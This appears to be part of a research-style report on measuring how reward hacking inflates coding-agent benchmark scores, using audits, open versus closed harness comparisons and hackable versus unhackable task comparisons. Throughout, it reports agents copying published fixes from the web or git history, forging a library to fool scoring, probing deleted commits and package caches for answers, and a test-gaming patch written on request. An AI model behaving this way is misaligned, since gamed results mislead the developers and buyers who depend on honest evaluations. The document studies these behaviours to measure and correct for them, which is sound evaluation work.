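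The automatic verdicts matched the reviewers' in all 31 cases where the two reviewers fully agreed. Only one of those cases was a legitimate pass, so the check provides almost no evidence about how often the system wrongly flags legitimate passes. It also leaves out all the cases that people found difficult. A random sample of the accepted passes would be a better test.

The study's main results are large enough that moderate labelling errors wouldn't overturn them. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that every compared model had passed, the share with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Fable 5. In separate comparisons, the share was 11% for Fable 5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But these are shares of tasks, not of runs. A task counts if any passing attempt on it was a violation, so the figures depend on how many attempts each model made. For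 example, an agent that hacks a quarter of its passes, independently each time, would have a violation on 68% of the tasks that it passed four times.

A model that stops hacking may also start failing tasks, and a study that checks only passing runs leaves those failures out. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues tested whether this explained the fall in the violation rate by comparing the models on the 36 tasks both had passed. Fable 5's rate was still 67%, against 11% for Fable 5.1, so the selection explains little of the fall. A change in the set-up might explain more, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the repository's history.

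In a two-phase audit, each label stands for several runs, so a disputed label has a larger effect on the estimate. If a strict reviewer labels two of the 69 unflagged runs as hacked and a lenient one doesn't, the strict reviewer's estimate of the hacked share is 2.2 points higher, a difference nearly as large as the standard error. Reading more runs doesn't reduce this difference. Two people can independently label part of the sample, and the evaluator can report the hacked share under each person's labels.

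Clearer rules reduce disputes. CAISI ran several language models as reviewers, looked at the cases where they disagreed, and rewrote the rules that caused the confusion. Its reviewers also became much more reliable on capture-the-flag challenges once they had the intended solution to compare with. Stating the rules more clearly in the agents' instructions reduced false alarms too.

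## What does running the same task with and without the loophole show?

An audit can show that an agent hacked a task, but not whether it would have solved the task anyway. To find out, an evaluator can close the loophole and run the same agent on the same task again. The open harness leaves the hack available, for example by letting the agent reach the internet or read the repository's later history. The closed harness blocks the hack and keeps the model, instructions, time limit and tests the same. The evaluator then compares the two pass rates. This doesn't require reading transcripts or judging the agent's conduct, but the evaluator still has to decide which loopholes to close.

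### Four groups of runs

Each task belongs to one of four groups, depending on what the agent would do in each harness. The table below uses the 800 hackable tasks from the worked example, where the agent passed 560 and hacked 140 of those. We assume that the agent could have solved half of the 140 without the hack, and that in 16 of the failed runs it would have solved the task if it hadn't spent its time on a hack that didn't work.

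| Group | Open harness | Closed harness | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves either way | Pass | Pass | 490 |
| Passes only with the loophole | Pass | Fail | 70 |
| Solves only without the loophole | Fail | Pass | 16 |
| Fails either way | Fail | Fail | 224 |

The 490 tasks that the agent solves either way include 70 that it hacked without needing to. The agent passes 560 tasks in the open harness and 506 in the closed one, so the gap is 54 tasks, or 6.75 percentage points. In general,

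open pass rate − closed pass rate = passes only with the loophole − solves only without it

The gap is therefore a net figure. It equals the score inflation, but it understates the number of tasks the agent passed only because of the loophole, which is 70 here.

An evaluator can't work out the size of any group from the two pass rates alone. In the example, the number of tasks that the agent passes only with the loophole could be anywhere from 54 to 294. The usual shortcut is to assume that the agent would also pass, with the loophole open, any task it solves with the loophole closed. Then the pass rate with the loophole closed is the share of tasks that the agent passes either way, and the gap between the two rates is the share that it passes only with the loophole.

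That assumption can fail. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding agent that often tried to find the official fix with git, the program that stores a project's history. When the researchers lifted their ban on the relevant git commands, the agent's score fell slightly. They think the agent was bad at this kind of hacking and did better when it worked on the problem. Under the ban, the agent also got a warning each time it tried a forbidden command, which may have led it to return to the problem.

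Agents often get different results on the same task by chance, so an evaluator who records which tasks changed can still miscount the groups. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 several times on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. It passed 57.45% of tasks in an average run and 63.10% in at least one of two runs, so a second attempt added 5.65 points. In two runs with the same setup, about 41 tasks would therefore pass only in the first and another 41 only in the second. An evaluator who ran each harness once would see about that many changes in each direction even if closing the loophole had no effect. Chance doesn't bias the gap, because the two directions cancel on average, but it makes both of the middle groups in the table look too large. Running each task several times in each harness reduces the problem.

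Grading the same program twice avoids differences between runs, so any difference in the results comes from the checks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes putting every finished program through an ordinary check, which certain exploits can fool, and a stricter check that blocks them. A strict check can still fail a program for unrelated reasons, so the researchers counted a hack only if they also found one of the exploits in the code. This method works for tampering but not for copied fixes, which pass both checks. Only a new run can show what the agent would have done without the fix.

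### Cursor's study

Cursor sells an AI coding tool and trains its own coding model, Composer. In June 2026, it combined an audit with a paired comparison on SWE-Bench Pro. In the audit, described by Jain, a language model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

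For the strict harness, Cursor deleted the project's history before the agent started and restored it for scoring. It also blocked network access, except through a proxy for installing packages from approved registries. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% under the standard harness and 73.0% under the strict one. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the passes under the standard harness.

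| | Tasks (approximate) | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, standard harness | 637 | 87.1% |
| Hacked passes | 401 | 55% |
| Honest passes | 236 | 32% |
| Passes, strict harness | 534 | 73.0% |

Hacked passes make up 55% of all runs, but the score inflation is only 14.1 points, or 103 tasks. Suppose that under the strict harness the agent would again pass the 236 tasks it had passed honestly and fail the 94 it had failed. The other 298 of its 534 strict passes must then be on tasks it had hacked under the standard harness. On that assumption, it could have solved about 74% of the hacked tasks by itself and needed the published fix for the other 26%.

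The 74% is less certain than the 14.1 points. If the agent had solved all 94 failed tasks under the strict harness, 204 of the strict passes would be on hacked tasks, or 51%. If it had lost some of its honest passes, the figure would be above 74%.

The honest pass rate of 32% measures how often the agent wrote its own working fix when it could have looked one up, while the strict score of 73% measures how often it could write one when looking it up was much harder. A company that wants an agent to repair private software, for which no published fix exists, should care about the 73%. Counting every hacked run as a failure would give 32% and suggest that the agent can't do most of these tasks, though it did more than twice as many once it had to. But a developer who trains a model on these tasks should worry about the hacked passes, because training would reward copying whether or not the agent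 needed it.

The auditor is itself a detector, and Jain doesn't report its sensitivity or specificity. If it caught 90% of the hacks and left 95% of honest passes unflagged, the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise the hacked share to 68% and lower the honest pass rate to 28%. If it caught 95% of hacks but left only 80% of honest passes unflagged, the hacked share would be 57% and the honest pass rate 37%. In both cases, the agent could still have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks it hacked. The 14.1-point gap doesn't depend on the auditor because it comes only from test results.

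Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. Jain uses the findings to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor published a larger gap for its own model than for Opus 4.8, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's gap.

### Why do the gaps differ so much?

On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer 2.5 fell 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point. Cursor also ran the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

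| Model | Gap on SWE-Bench Pro | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, strict | Gap on Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 14.1 points | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Under 1 point | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |

On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scores almost three points higher than Opus 4.6 under the standard harness but more than four points lower under the strict one. A buyer who compared only the standard scores would pick the agent that does worse without the leaks.

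The gaps depend both on how often an agent hacks and on how often it needed to, so they don't by themselves establish Jain's conclusion that hacking is far more common in newer models. Composer's 20.7-point gap is larger than Opus 4.8's, but Composer may have hacked less. An agent that passed by hacking in 30% of runs, and could have solved 31% of those tasks honestly, would have the same gap. Unless the strict harness made Composer fail some tasks it would have passed honestly, the gap does mean that Composer passed by hacking in at least 20.7% of its runs, which is about 28% of its passes.

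A small gap doesn't show that a model rarely hacks, either. METR saw Opus 4.6 try to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risks.

Even on SWE-Bench Pro, two teams got different results for Opus 4.6. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon kept the internet off throughout and compared the benchmark's public containers, which still held the later history, with cleaned copies. Opus 4.6 scored 57.45% in the public containers and 50.58% in the cleaned copies, a gap of 6.87 points. Cursor found almost no gap for the same model, even though it closed both the history and the web. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain warns that the gaps depend on the prompts. For example, telling the model to keep working without stopping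 led to more hacking attempts.

Gupta and colleagues show how large the effect of a prompt can be. Under ordinary instructions, the small open model Qwen3.6 27B rarely used the loophole and scored only 1.7 points more with the later history than without it. When they told it to study a file's history before editing, its score rose to 66.8%, 17.1 points above its score in the cleaned containers. They don't report a run with those instructions in the cleaned containers, so some of the increase could come from legitimate use of older history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also reports uneven effects. Removing the later history from the Multilingual tasks raised none of eight models' scores, and it lowered Opus 4.7's by 8.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

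A paired comparison can also show that a detector misses hacks. Gupta and colleagues counted a confirmed leak whenever an agent opened the exact commit (a saved change in the project's history) that contained the official fix and then passed. For GPT-5.4, confirmed leaks were 5.33% and the gap was 3.32 points, which makes sense if the model could have solved some of those tasks anyway. For Opus 4.6, confirmed leaks were 4.67%, less than the gap of 6.87 points. Score inflation can't exceed the rate of hacked passes, so either the count was too low or the cleaned containers made the agent fail some tasks it would otherwise have passed honestly. The count was almost certainly too low, since it left out agents that read the fix with a different git command or found it in a neighbouring commit.

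### What else changes when the loophole closes?

The gap equals the score inflation only if closing the loophole affects nothing except the hack, which is hard to arrange. Cutting off the internet also takes away documentation. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin explain that their company, Poolside, hesitated to block GitHub because agents legitimately use it to read the source code of libraries a project depends on. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some bug reports link to images or discussions that an agent can't open without web access. An agent that loses such help will fail some tasks it could have solved honestly, which makes the closed score too low and the gap too large.

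The same paper describes a stricter rule for agents whose git commands the researchers couldn't fully disable. They counted a successful run as a failure if its transcript contained either of two common commands for reading the project's history. This rule fails agents that looked only at legitimate past changes, as well as agents that found the fix but could have written one themselves. The resulting score is closer to an honest pass rate than to a loophole-free solve rate, so subtracting it from the open score will usually overstate the inflation.

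An experiment by Ludwig and colleagues gives some idea of how much legitimate help the internet provides. They tested three models on SWE-bench Multilingual with the network open or closed, and with or without an instruction to write an original solution and not look for an existing one. They had already removed the later history from every container.

| Model | Open | Closed | Open, with instruction | Closed, with instruction |
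|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Without the instruction, closing the network lowered the models' scores by 9 to 13 points. With it, two models dropped 0.3 points and the third gained 2.1. If the internet had been providing much legitimate help, scores should have dropped more with the instruction too. But the instruction also told the agents not to seek outside "hints or information", so they may have stopped reading documentation as well. Legitimate help may therefore account for part of the 9 to 13 point drop.

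Agents may also waste effort looking for a loophole that the evaluator has closed. Gui tested this on 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui blocked the network, deleted the later commit history and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models attempted each task three times, and at least one model searched for the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks.

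The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled. Agents looked for later commits in the project's branches, then for deleted commits in git's internal storage, and then for a newer copy of the code elsewhere on the disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux's networking code. It guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files the repository had been copied from. It looked there, searched git's storage, tried the kernel project's website and checked the system's package caches before giving up and writing its own plan.

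This kind of searching uses time and fills the agent's limited working memory, so the agent probably solves fewer tasks. Any such loss makes the closed score too low and the gap too large. Gui doesn't report how often the agents solved the tasks, but Ludwig and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the loss. In their closed harness, without the instruction, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to reach the project's published code in 66.1% of runs and searched for later history in 38.7%, and neither ever worked. The instruction stopped nearly all of this. With the network closed, it raised the score of two models by about two points and left the third almost unchanged. On DeepSWE, their other benchmark, it raised all three scores, by 0.9 to 4.7 points. Each of these changes could be chance, but together they suggest that the searching lowers scores by a few points at most.

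The loss may be even smaller for Opus 4.8, the model in Cursor's study. Gui also tested it, and the only behavior that matched a hacking pattern was ordinary engineering on the task about a failing build. It's odd that the model hardly looked for fixes here when it retrieved so many in Cursor's study. But the tasks, prompts and permissions were all different, so Opus 4.8 may still have looked for fixes in Cursor's strict harness.

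Loopholes that stay open make the gap too small instead, because the agent can still pass some tasks by hacking in the closed harness, which makes the closed score too high. Cursor's strict harness, for instance, still let agents download packages. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to download a release of the project it was repairing to copy its code, and a later release would normally contain the fix. Closing one loophole can also lead agents to use another. When Dan and colleagues shut off the network, some agents that couldn't download a software library forged one in a part of the system that the original scoring would have trusted. These runs passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed when the researchers applied the submitted changes to a clean copy.

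No harness can stop a model from recalling its training data. With the network closed and no added instruction, Ludwig and colleagues' judges found that 26.3% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's runs passed with the help of a shortcut, nearly always a remembered fix. If recall counts as hacking, and the model could not have solved any of those tasks without it, the loophole-free solve rate would be about 51% instead of 76.9%. That estimate is probably much too low. Human reviewers checked 100 runs from this condition and agreed with the judges on only 70 about whether a shortcut had worked. The model's score also didn't fall when the researchers told it not to use remembered code, but since a model can't forget on request, it may only have stopped mentioning what it remembered.

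### Two revisions of SWE-Bench Pro

Two teams revised SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, and their before-and-after results should be interpreted differently. Zheng, Shang and colleagues produced SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which blocks code-hosting sites, hides leftover test files and refines 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues, who made the competing SWE-Bench Pro V2, report that in Verified's main comparison, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes once the leaks were blocked.

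If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model lost 25.4% of them and gained 2.1% without the loophole, a net fall of 23.4 points. The 15 gains are fewer than the about 41 that chance alone would produce between two identical runs of Opus 4.6. That number varies between models, but there is little sign here of tasks that the model could solve only without the loophole. The 186 losses are harder to interpret because they include passes that depended on a leaked answer, passes that changed by chance, and perhaps honest passes that relied on a blocked site.

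While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues made a narrower comparison, covering only the 351 passes in which a model had copied the reference solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the models still passed in about 68% of these cases, close to the 74% estimated from Cursor's totals. The 114 lost passes amount to 15.6% of the benchmark. The comparison doesn't fully measure inflation because it leaves out every task on which the model didn't copy.

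The finished V2 can't be compared with the original in this way, because scores went up after the loopholes closed. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5% when Gupta and colleagues ran it on the original tasks with the later history still available, and 99.4% on V2. The two teams used different harnesses, but most of the increase probably comes from repairs to the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the original tasks were broken, many of them because the tests rejected correct work. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions for 27 tasks. Every model configuration had failed 18 of these before the change, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Measuring inflation on V2 would require running the repaired tasks in both an open and a closed harness.

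Broken tasks also distort paired comparisons on the original benchmark. In one such task, the agent had to report the name of an application, and the hidden test required "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". An agent that followed the instructions would fail unless it copied the official fix, so the task would count as one it passes only with the loophole, even though it can do the work. Cursor used the original tasks, so its 14.1-point gap probably includes some cases like this, and the 73.0% probably understates what Opus 4.8 can do.

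Repairing the tasks limits the comparison in a different way. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. With the network closed, it solved 99.4% of the tasks, so even an agent that copied every answer could score at most 0.6 percentage points higher on this benchmark.

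## What does comparing hackable tasks with unhackable ones show?

A paired comparison needs every task in two forms, one with the loophole open and one with it closed. Often each task exists in only one form, because the evaluator has strengthened the checks on some tasks and left the others as they were. In the worked example, the 800 hackable tasks and the 200 unhackable ones are different tasks, and the agent passes 70% of the hackable set and 59% of the unhackable set. The gap of 11 percentage points is a simple estimate of score inflation, but it may also reflect other differences between the two sets.

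### When does the gap equal score inflation?

Let *P*<sub>H</sub> and *P*<sub>U</sub> be the pass rates on the hackable and unhackable tasks, and let *L*<sub>H</sub> and *L*<sub>U</sub> be the loophole-free solve rates. Score inflation on the hackable tasks is *P*<sub>H</sub> − *L*<sub>H</sub>. Hacks don't work on the unhackable tasks, so if the checks there also accept all valid work, *P*<sub>U</sub> equals *L*<sub>U</sub>. The gap is then

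*P*<sub>H</sub> − *P*<sub>U</sub> = (*P*<sub>H</sub> − *L*<sub>H</sub>) + (*L*<sub>H</sub> − *L*<sub>U</sub>)

The gap is the score inflation plus the difference between the two loophole-free solve rates. It equals the inflation only if the agent would solve the same share of both sets with no hacks to use. The tasks don't have to match one by one, since only the averages matter. If the evaluator had chosen at random which tasks to harden, the averages would differ only by chance. In practice, people harden the tasks whose checks they know how to fix, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest.

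Errors in the labels also affect the gap. Suppose 30 of the 200 "unhackable" tasks have loopholes that nobody found, and these raise the agent's pass rate on those 30 tasks by 16 points. The pass rate on the whole unhackable set is then 2.4 points too high, and the gap is 2.4 points too small. Strengthened checks that reject valid solutions make the gap too large.

### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose developers have rated each task in the example as easy or hard. Three quarters of the unhackable tasks are easy, compared with half of the hackable ones.

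| | Hackable tasks passed | Unhackable tasks passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 312 of 400 (78%) | 96 of 150 (64%) | 14 points |
| Hard | 248 of 400 (62%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 18 points |
| All | 560 of 800 (70%) | 118 of 200 (59%) | 11 points |

The overall gap is smaller than the gap for easy tasks and the gap for hard tasks. This looks like a mistake in the arithmetic, but it happens because the unhackable set has more easy tasks, which raises its overall pass rate. To remove the effect, the evaluator can work out what the unhackable pass rate would be with the same mix as the hackable tasks:

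0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 44% = 54%

The adjusted gap is 70 − 54 = 16 points. The raw gap was 5 points too small because the sets' shares of easy tasks differ by 25 points, and the agent's solve rate differs by 20 points between easy and hard tasks (0.25 × 20 = 5).

The adjustment makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the 50 hard unhackable tasks now count for half of it. The standard error of the gap rises from 3.8 to 4.3 points. The 95% interval is 3.5 to 18.5 points for the raw gap and 7.5 to 24.5 for the adjusted one.

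The adjusted figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. In the paired comparison, closing the loophole on these 800 tasks lowered the pass rate by only 6.75 points. If that is right, the raw gap of 11 points was already too large, and the adjustment widened it. Overly strict checks could be the reason. If the strengthened checks rejected one in seven valid solutions, as hardening may have done on Terminal Bench, the agent actually solved about 75% of the easy unhackable tasks and 51% of the hard ones. With an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, that gives a pass rate of 63% and a gap of 7 points. In the raw figure, the excess of easy unhackable tasks had offset part of the error from the strict checks.

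### Adjusting for more than one characteristic

Statisticians call the calculation above post-stratification. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes it as a way to apply a study's results to a population with a different make-up. For any number of strata, the estimated loophole-free solve rate on the hackable tasks is

*L*<sub>H</sub> ≈ *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>K</sub>*p*<sub>K</sub>

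where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of hackable tasks in stratum *k* and *p*<sub>k</sub> is the pass rate on the unhackable tasks in that stratum. The method assumes that, within each stratum, the agent would solve hackable and unhackable tasks equally often if there were no hacks.

Tasks also differ in characteristics such as programming language, size of the fix and kind of work, and the number of strata grows quickly as these are added. Four difficulty bands, nine languages and ten kinds of work make 360 strata, more than there are unhackable tasks in the example. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this problem. The evaluator fits a statistical model that predicts, from a task's characteristics, the probability *e* that it is hackable. Each unhackable task gets a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*), the odds that a task like it is hackable. The review recommends odds weights when the target population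 is separate from the one studied, as the hackable tasks are here.

The two methods agree when difficulty is the only characteristic. There are 400 hackable and 150 unhackable easy tasks, so the odds that an easy task is hackable are 400/150, or about 2.67. The odds for a hard task are 400/50, or 8. Each unhackable task is weighted by the odds for its difficulty. The weighted number of passes is 96 × 2.67 + 22 × 8 = 432, which is again 54% of 800. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 200 tasks to 150.

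Both methods need overlap: every stratum with hackable tasks must also have some unhackable ones. If the unhackable set had no hard tasks, there would be no pass rate for the formula, and the odds of a hard task being hackable would be infinite. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) says that neither later adjustments nor data on more characteristics can fix this. Some weighting methods handle limited overlap better than others, but *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) notes that all the methods it covers need some.

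Sometimes more effort can't create the missing overlap. For example, no check can tell secure deletion from ordinary deletion inside Terminal Bench's container, so that task can't have an unhackable version. The evaluator can leave such tasks out and report a gap for the rest. In the example with easy and hard tasks, if there were no hard unhackable tasks, that would be the 14-point gap on easy tasks, which is a legitimate estimate of inflation on those tasks only. To say anything about the hard tasks, the evaluator would have to put limits on the missing solve rate.

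Very little overlap is almost as bad. With only two hard unhackable tasks, the agent would pass neither, one or both, and the estimated solve rate on the hackable set would be 32%, 57% or 82%. The adjusted gap can still be calculated from so few tasks, so an evaluator should publish the number of unhackable tasks in each stratum along with it.

Even a correct gap applies only to the mix of tasks it was measured on, because agents hack easy and hard tasks at different rates. Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three text games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Across most of the models and games, agents hacked more often with each step up in difficulty. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier, perhaps because an agent needs to understand a complicated codebase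 even to cheat in it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that inflation is at least as high on hard tasks as on easy ones. In the example, the inflation estimate would be 18 points for a company that plans to use the agent only on hard tasks.

### How should difficulty be measured?

The size of the bias depends on how much difficulty matters to the agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard breaks down the results of 88 entries by the time that developers thought each fix would take. Three of them show the range:

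| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Suppose the share of tasks rated under 15 minutes were 25 percentage points higher in the unhackable set than in the hackable set, and the share rated 1 to 4 hours were 25 points lower. The raw gap would then be 14.5 points too small for GPT-5, about 12 for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Opus 5. Although every agent faces the same two sets of tasks, this bias cancels in a ranking only between agents whose performance drops by about the same amount on hard tasks. Even if neither model hacked at all, the raw gaps would make Opus 5 appear to hack more than GPT-5.

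What is hard for a person may not be hard for a model, so pass rates can be a useful measure of difficulty, but only if they come from runs with the loopholes closed. Otherwise, hacks raise them. In the example, the agent passes 62% of the hard hackable tasks and 64% of the easy unhackable ones. An evaluator who sorted tasks by pass rate would treat these two groups as equally difficult, find a gap of −2 points and conclude that there was no inflation. Using other models' pass rates has the same flaw if those models use the same loopholes.

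Human ratings of difficulty don't have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the developers who screened the candidate tasks also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write each fix. Hacks couldn't distort these estimates because no agent's results went into them. The estimates are coarse, though, with more than half of the 500 tasks in the band from 15 minutes to one hour. Hackable tasks could easily be nearer one end of that band than the other.

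The developers also rated difficulty on the assumption that each task was sound, so their ratings don't account for faulty tests. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 51 tasks that none of the top ten submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. Developers had rated 14% of them as fixes of under 15 minutes. Of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% as overspecified, meaning that their tests reject some reasonable correct fixes. At every level of human-rated difficulty, the flagged tasks had an average solve rate more than 50 percentage points below the others.

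This could badly distort a comparison between hackable and unhackable tasks. Across all difficulty levels, solve rates differed by 57 points between tasks with and without overspecified tests, so if such tests were 10 points more common in the unhackable set, they would add 5.7 points to the gap without any hacking. This imbalance is quite likely, because a test that demands one exact result is hard to pass, whether honestly or by hacking.

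### Rajan's comparison of 134 submissions

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried this comparison on real coding agents. The June version covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan showed Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the hidden tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the official check on the patches in which the model had expressed high confidence. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks. Rajan classed these tasks as hackable and compared them with the other 35.

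Rajan then looked up how 134 public submissions had done on the same 49 tasks. Their pass rate was 25.64 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on the others. Comparing only tasks in the same band of human-rated difficulty reduced the gap to 14.14 points, so about 45% of the raw gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier. After this adjustment, 123 of the 134 submissions still did better on the hackable tasks.

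Rajan combined the submissions using a method that medical researchers use for separate clinical trials, and got a 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points. The June paper concluded that frontier models more often produce wrong answers that pass on the flagged tasks.

The interval is much too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as if each had been run on its own set of tasks, when all of them used the same 49. If one of the 14 hackable tasks is very easy for reasons unrelated to its loophole, it raises the gap for nearly every submission. Replacing a hackable task that every submission fails with one that every submission passes would add about 7 points to all 134 gaps.

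Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. The tasks are a sample from a larger population of possible tasks, and if an agent attempts each of *n* tasks *K* times, the variance of its average score is

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the second term. Adding submissions to Rajan's comparison has a similar effect, since it averages out the quirks of individual agents but doesn't add any tasks. Suppose the tasks' average pass rates within a difficulty band have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with unlimited submissions, the standard error of the gap between 14 tasks and 35 others would be about

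0.3 × √(1/14 + 1/35) = 0.095

This gives a 95% margin of about 19 points either way, eight times as wide as the published one. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 33 points. Rajan also tested one agent trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 43% of the 14 tasks and 29% of the other 35. That gap is also about 14 points, but with only 49 tasks, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.53).

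*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same issue in repeated runs. Sixteen models attempted 99 programming problems five times each with each of two prompts. A typical model either always passed or always failed about four fifths of the problems, so five runs of one problem carried little more information than one run. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals for predicting scores on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed a correct interval by only 14%.

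The submissions aren't independent either. Liu and colleagues studied 134 submissions to the same leaderboard, probably the same ones. At least nine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different surrounding software. In pairs of leading submissions, the stronger one had typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one had solved. So the 123 positive gaps amount to far fewer than 123 independent pieces of evidence.

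The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that can't be estimated from these data. Rajan used the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose official fix failed in the test set-up. The remaining 49 come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy and 27 from Django. Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, and clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test. But two repositories are too few to estimate how much repositories differ, so a margin of 19 points applies at best to other Astropy and Django tasks.

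### What happened when Rajan checked the flags

In a revised version from November 2026, Rajan resampled tasks instead of submissions. Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of 14 tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the hackable set and calculated the gap for each. About 8% of the random sets had a gap at least as large as the real one. This implies a standard error of about 10 points, close to the rough calculation above, and means the gap could easily be due to chance.

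Rajan also found that three of the 14 tasks were wrongly flagged, because every patch that passed them was the official fix, either copied from the excerpt or reinvented. The other 11 each had a passing patch that behaved differently from the official fix. For those 11, the adjusted gap was 7.6 points, and a quarter of the random sets had a gap at least that large. The three wrongly flagged tasks had probably made the gap larger because their fixes were short and easy to find, which would help an honest agent too.

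A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found wrong patches that passed on 28 of the 49 tasks. So at least 17 tasks that Sonnet 4 had left in the comparison group were hackable, and a pass on them was not trustworthy. With the new labels, the adjusted gap was 28.6 points, and at most one of the 2,000 random sets matched it.

That result is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that weak tests caused the gap. Sonnet 5.5 passed the official check on only 32 of the 49 tasks, counting correct patches as well as hacks, even though it saw the tests and part of the answer. The comparison group of 21 tasks therefore included 17 that a strong model couldn't pass in three attempts. Some of those may be very hard and others may have overspecified tests, and honest agents will tend to fail both kinds. When Rajan split the tasks by whether the attacker had passed them at all, the gap was nearly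 the same, at 27.1 points.

The remedy is to compare hackable tasks only with other tasks that the attacker could pass, but there were only four of those, so there was very little overlap. Random sets chosen from passable tasks of similar difficulty matched the real gap 9% of the time. Rajan then combined three runs of the attacker, which left 39 passable tasks, 35 of them hackable in at least one run. For the 29 tasks that were hackable in at least two runs, the gap was 30.9 points, and only 1.4% of random sets matched it. Rajan calls the effect "real but modest", which seems fair for these tasks. Measuring its size would require a larger group of passable but unhackable tasks.

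The problem comes from defining "unhackable" as "the attacker failed". An attacker fails against a sound check, but also against one that rejects every solution, including honest ones, and only a sound check provides a fair comparison. An evaluator can tell the two apart by hardening a check and confirming that honest solutions still pass. If the labels are based only on failed attacks, the evaluator should at least confirm that an honest agent can sometimes pass each task labeled unhackable.

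Even a well-measured gap on these tasks might have little to do with reward hacking. Sonnet 4 saw the hidden tests and could tailor its patches to them. One of its patches left the old behaviour in place except when the two relevant test functions were running. Agents in the public submissions weren't supposed to see the tests, so they would have found it hard to do this on purpose. But a patch written in good faith that fixes only half of the problem can also pass a weak test. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the leading submissions' patches that had passed the original tests, but that figure doesn't separate cheating from mistakes.

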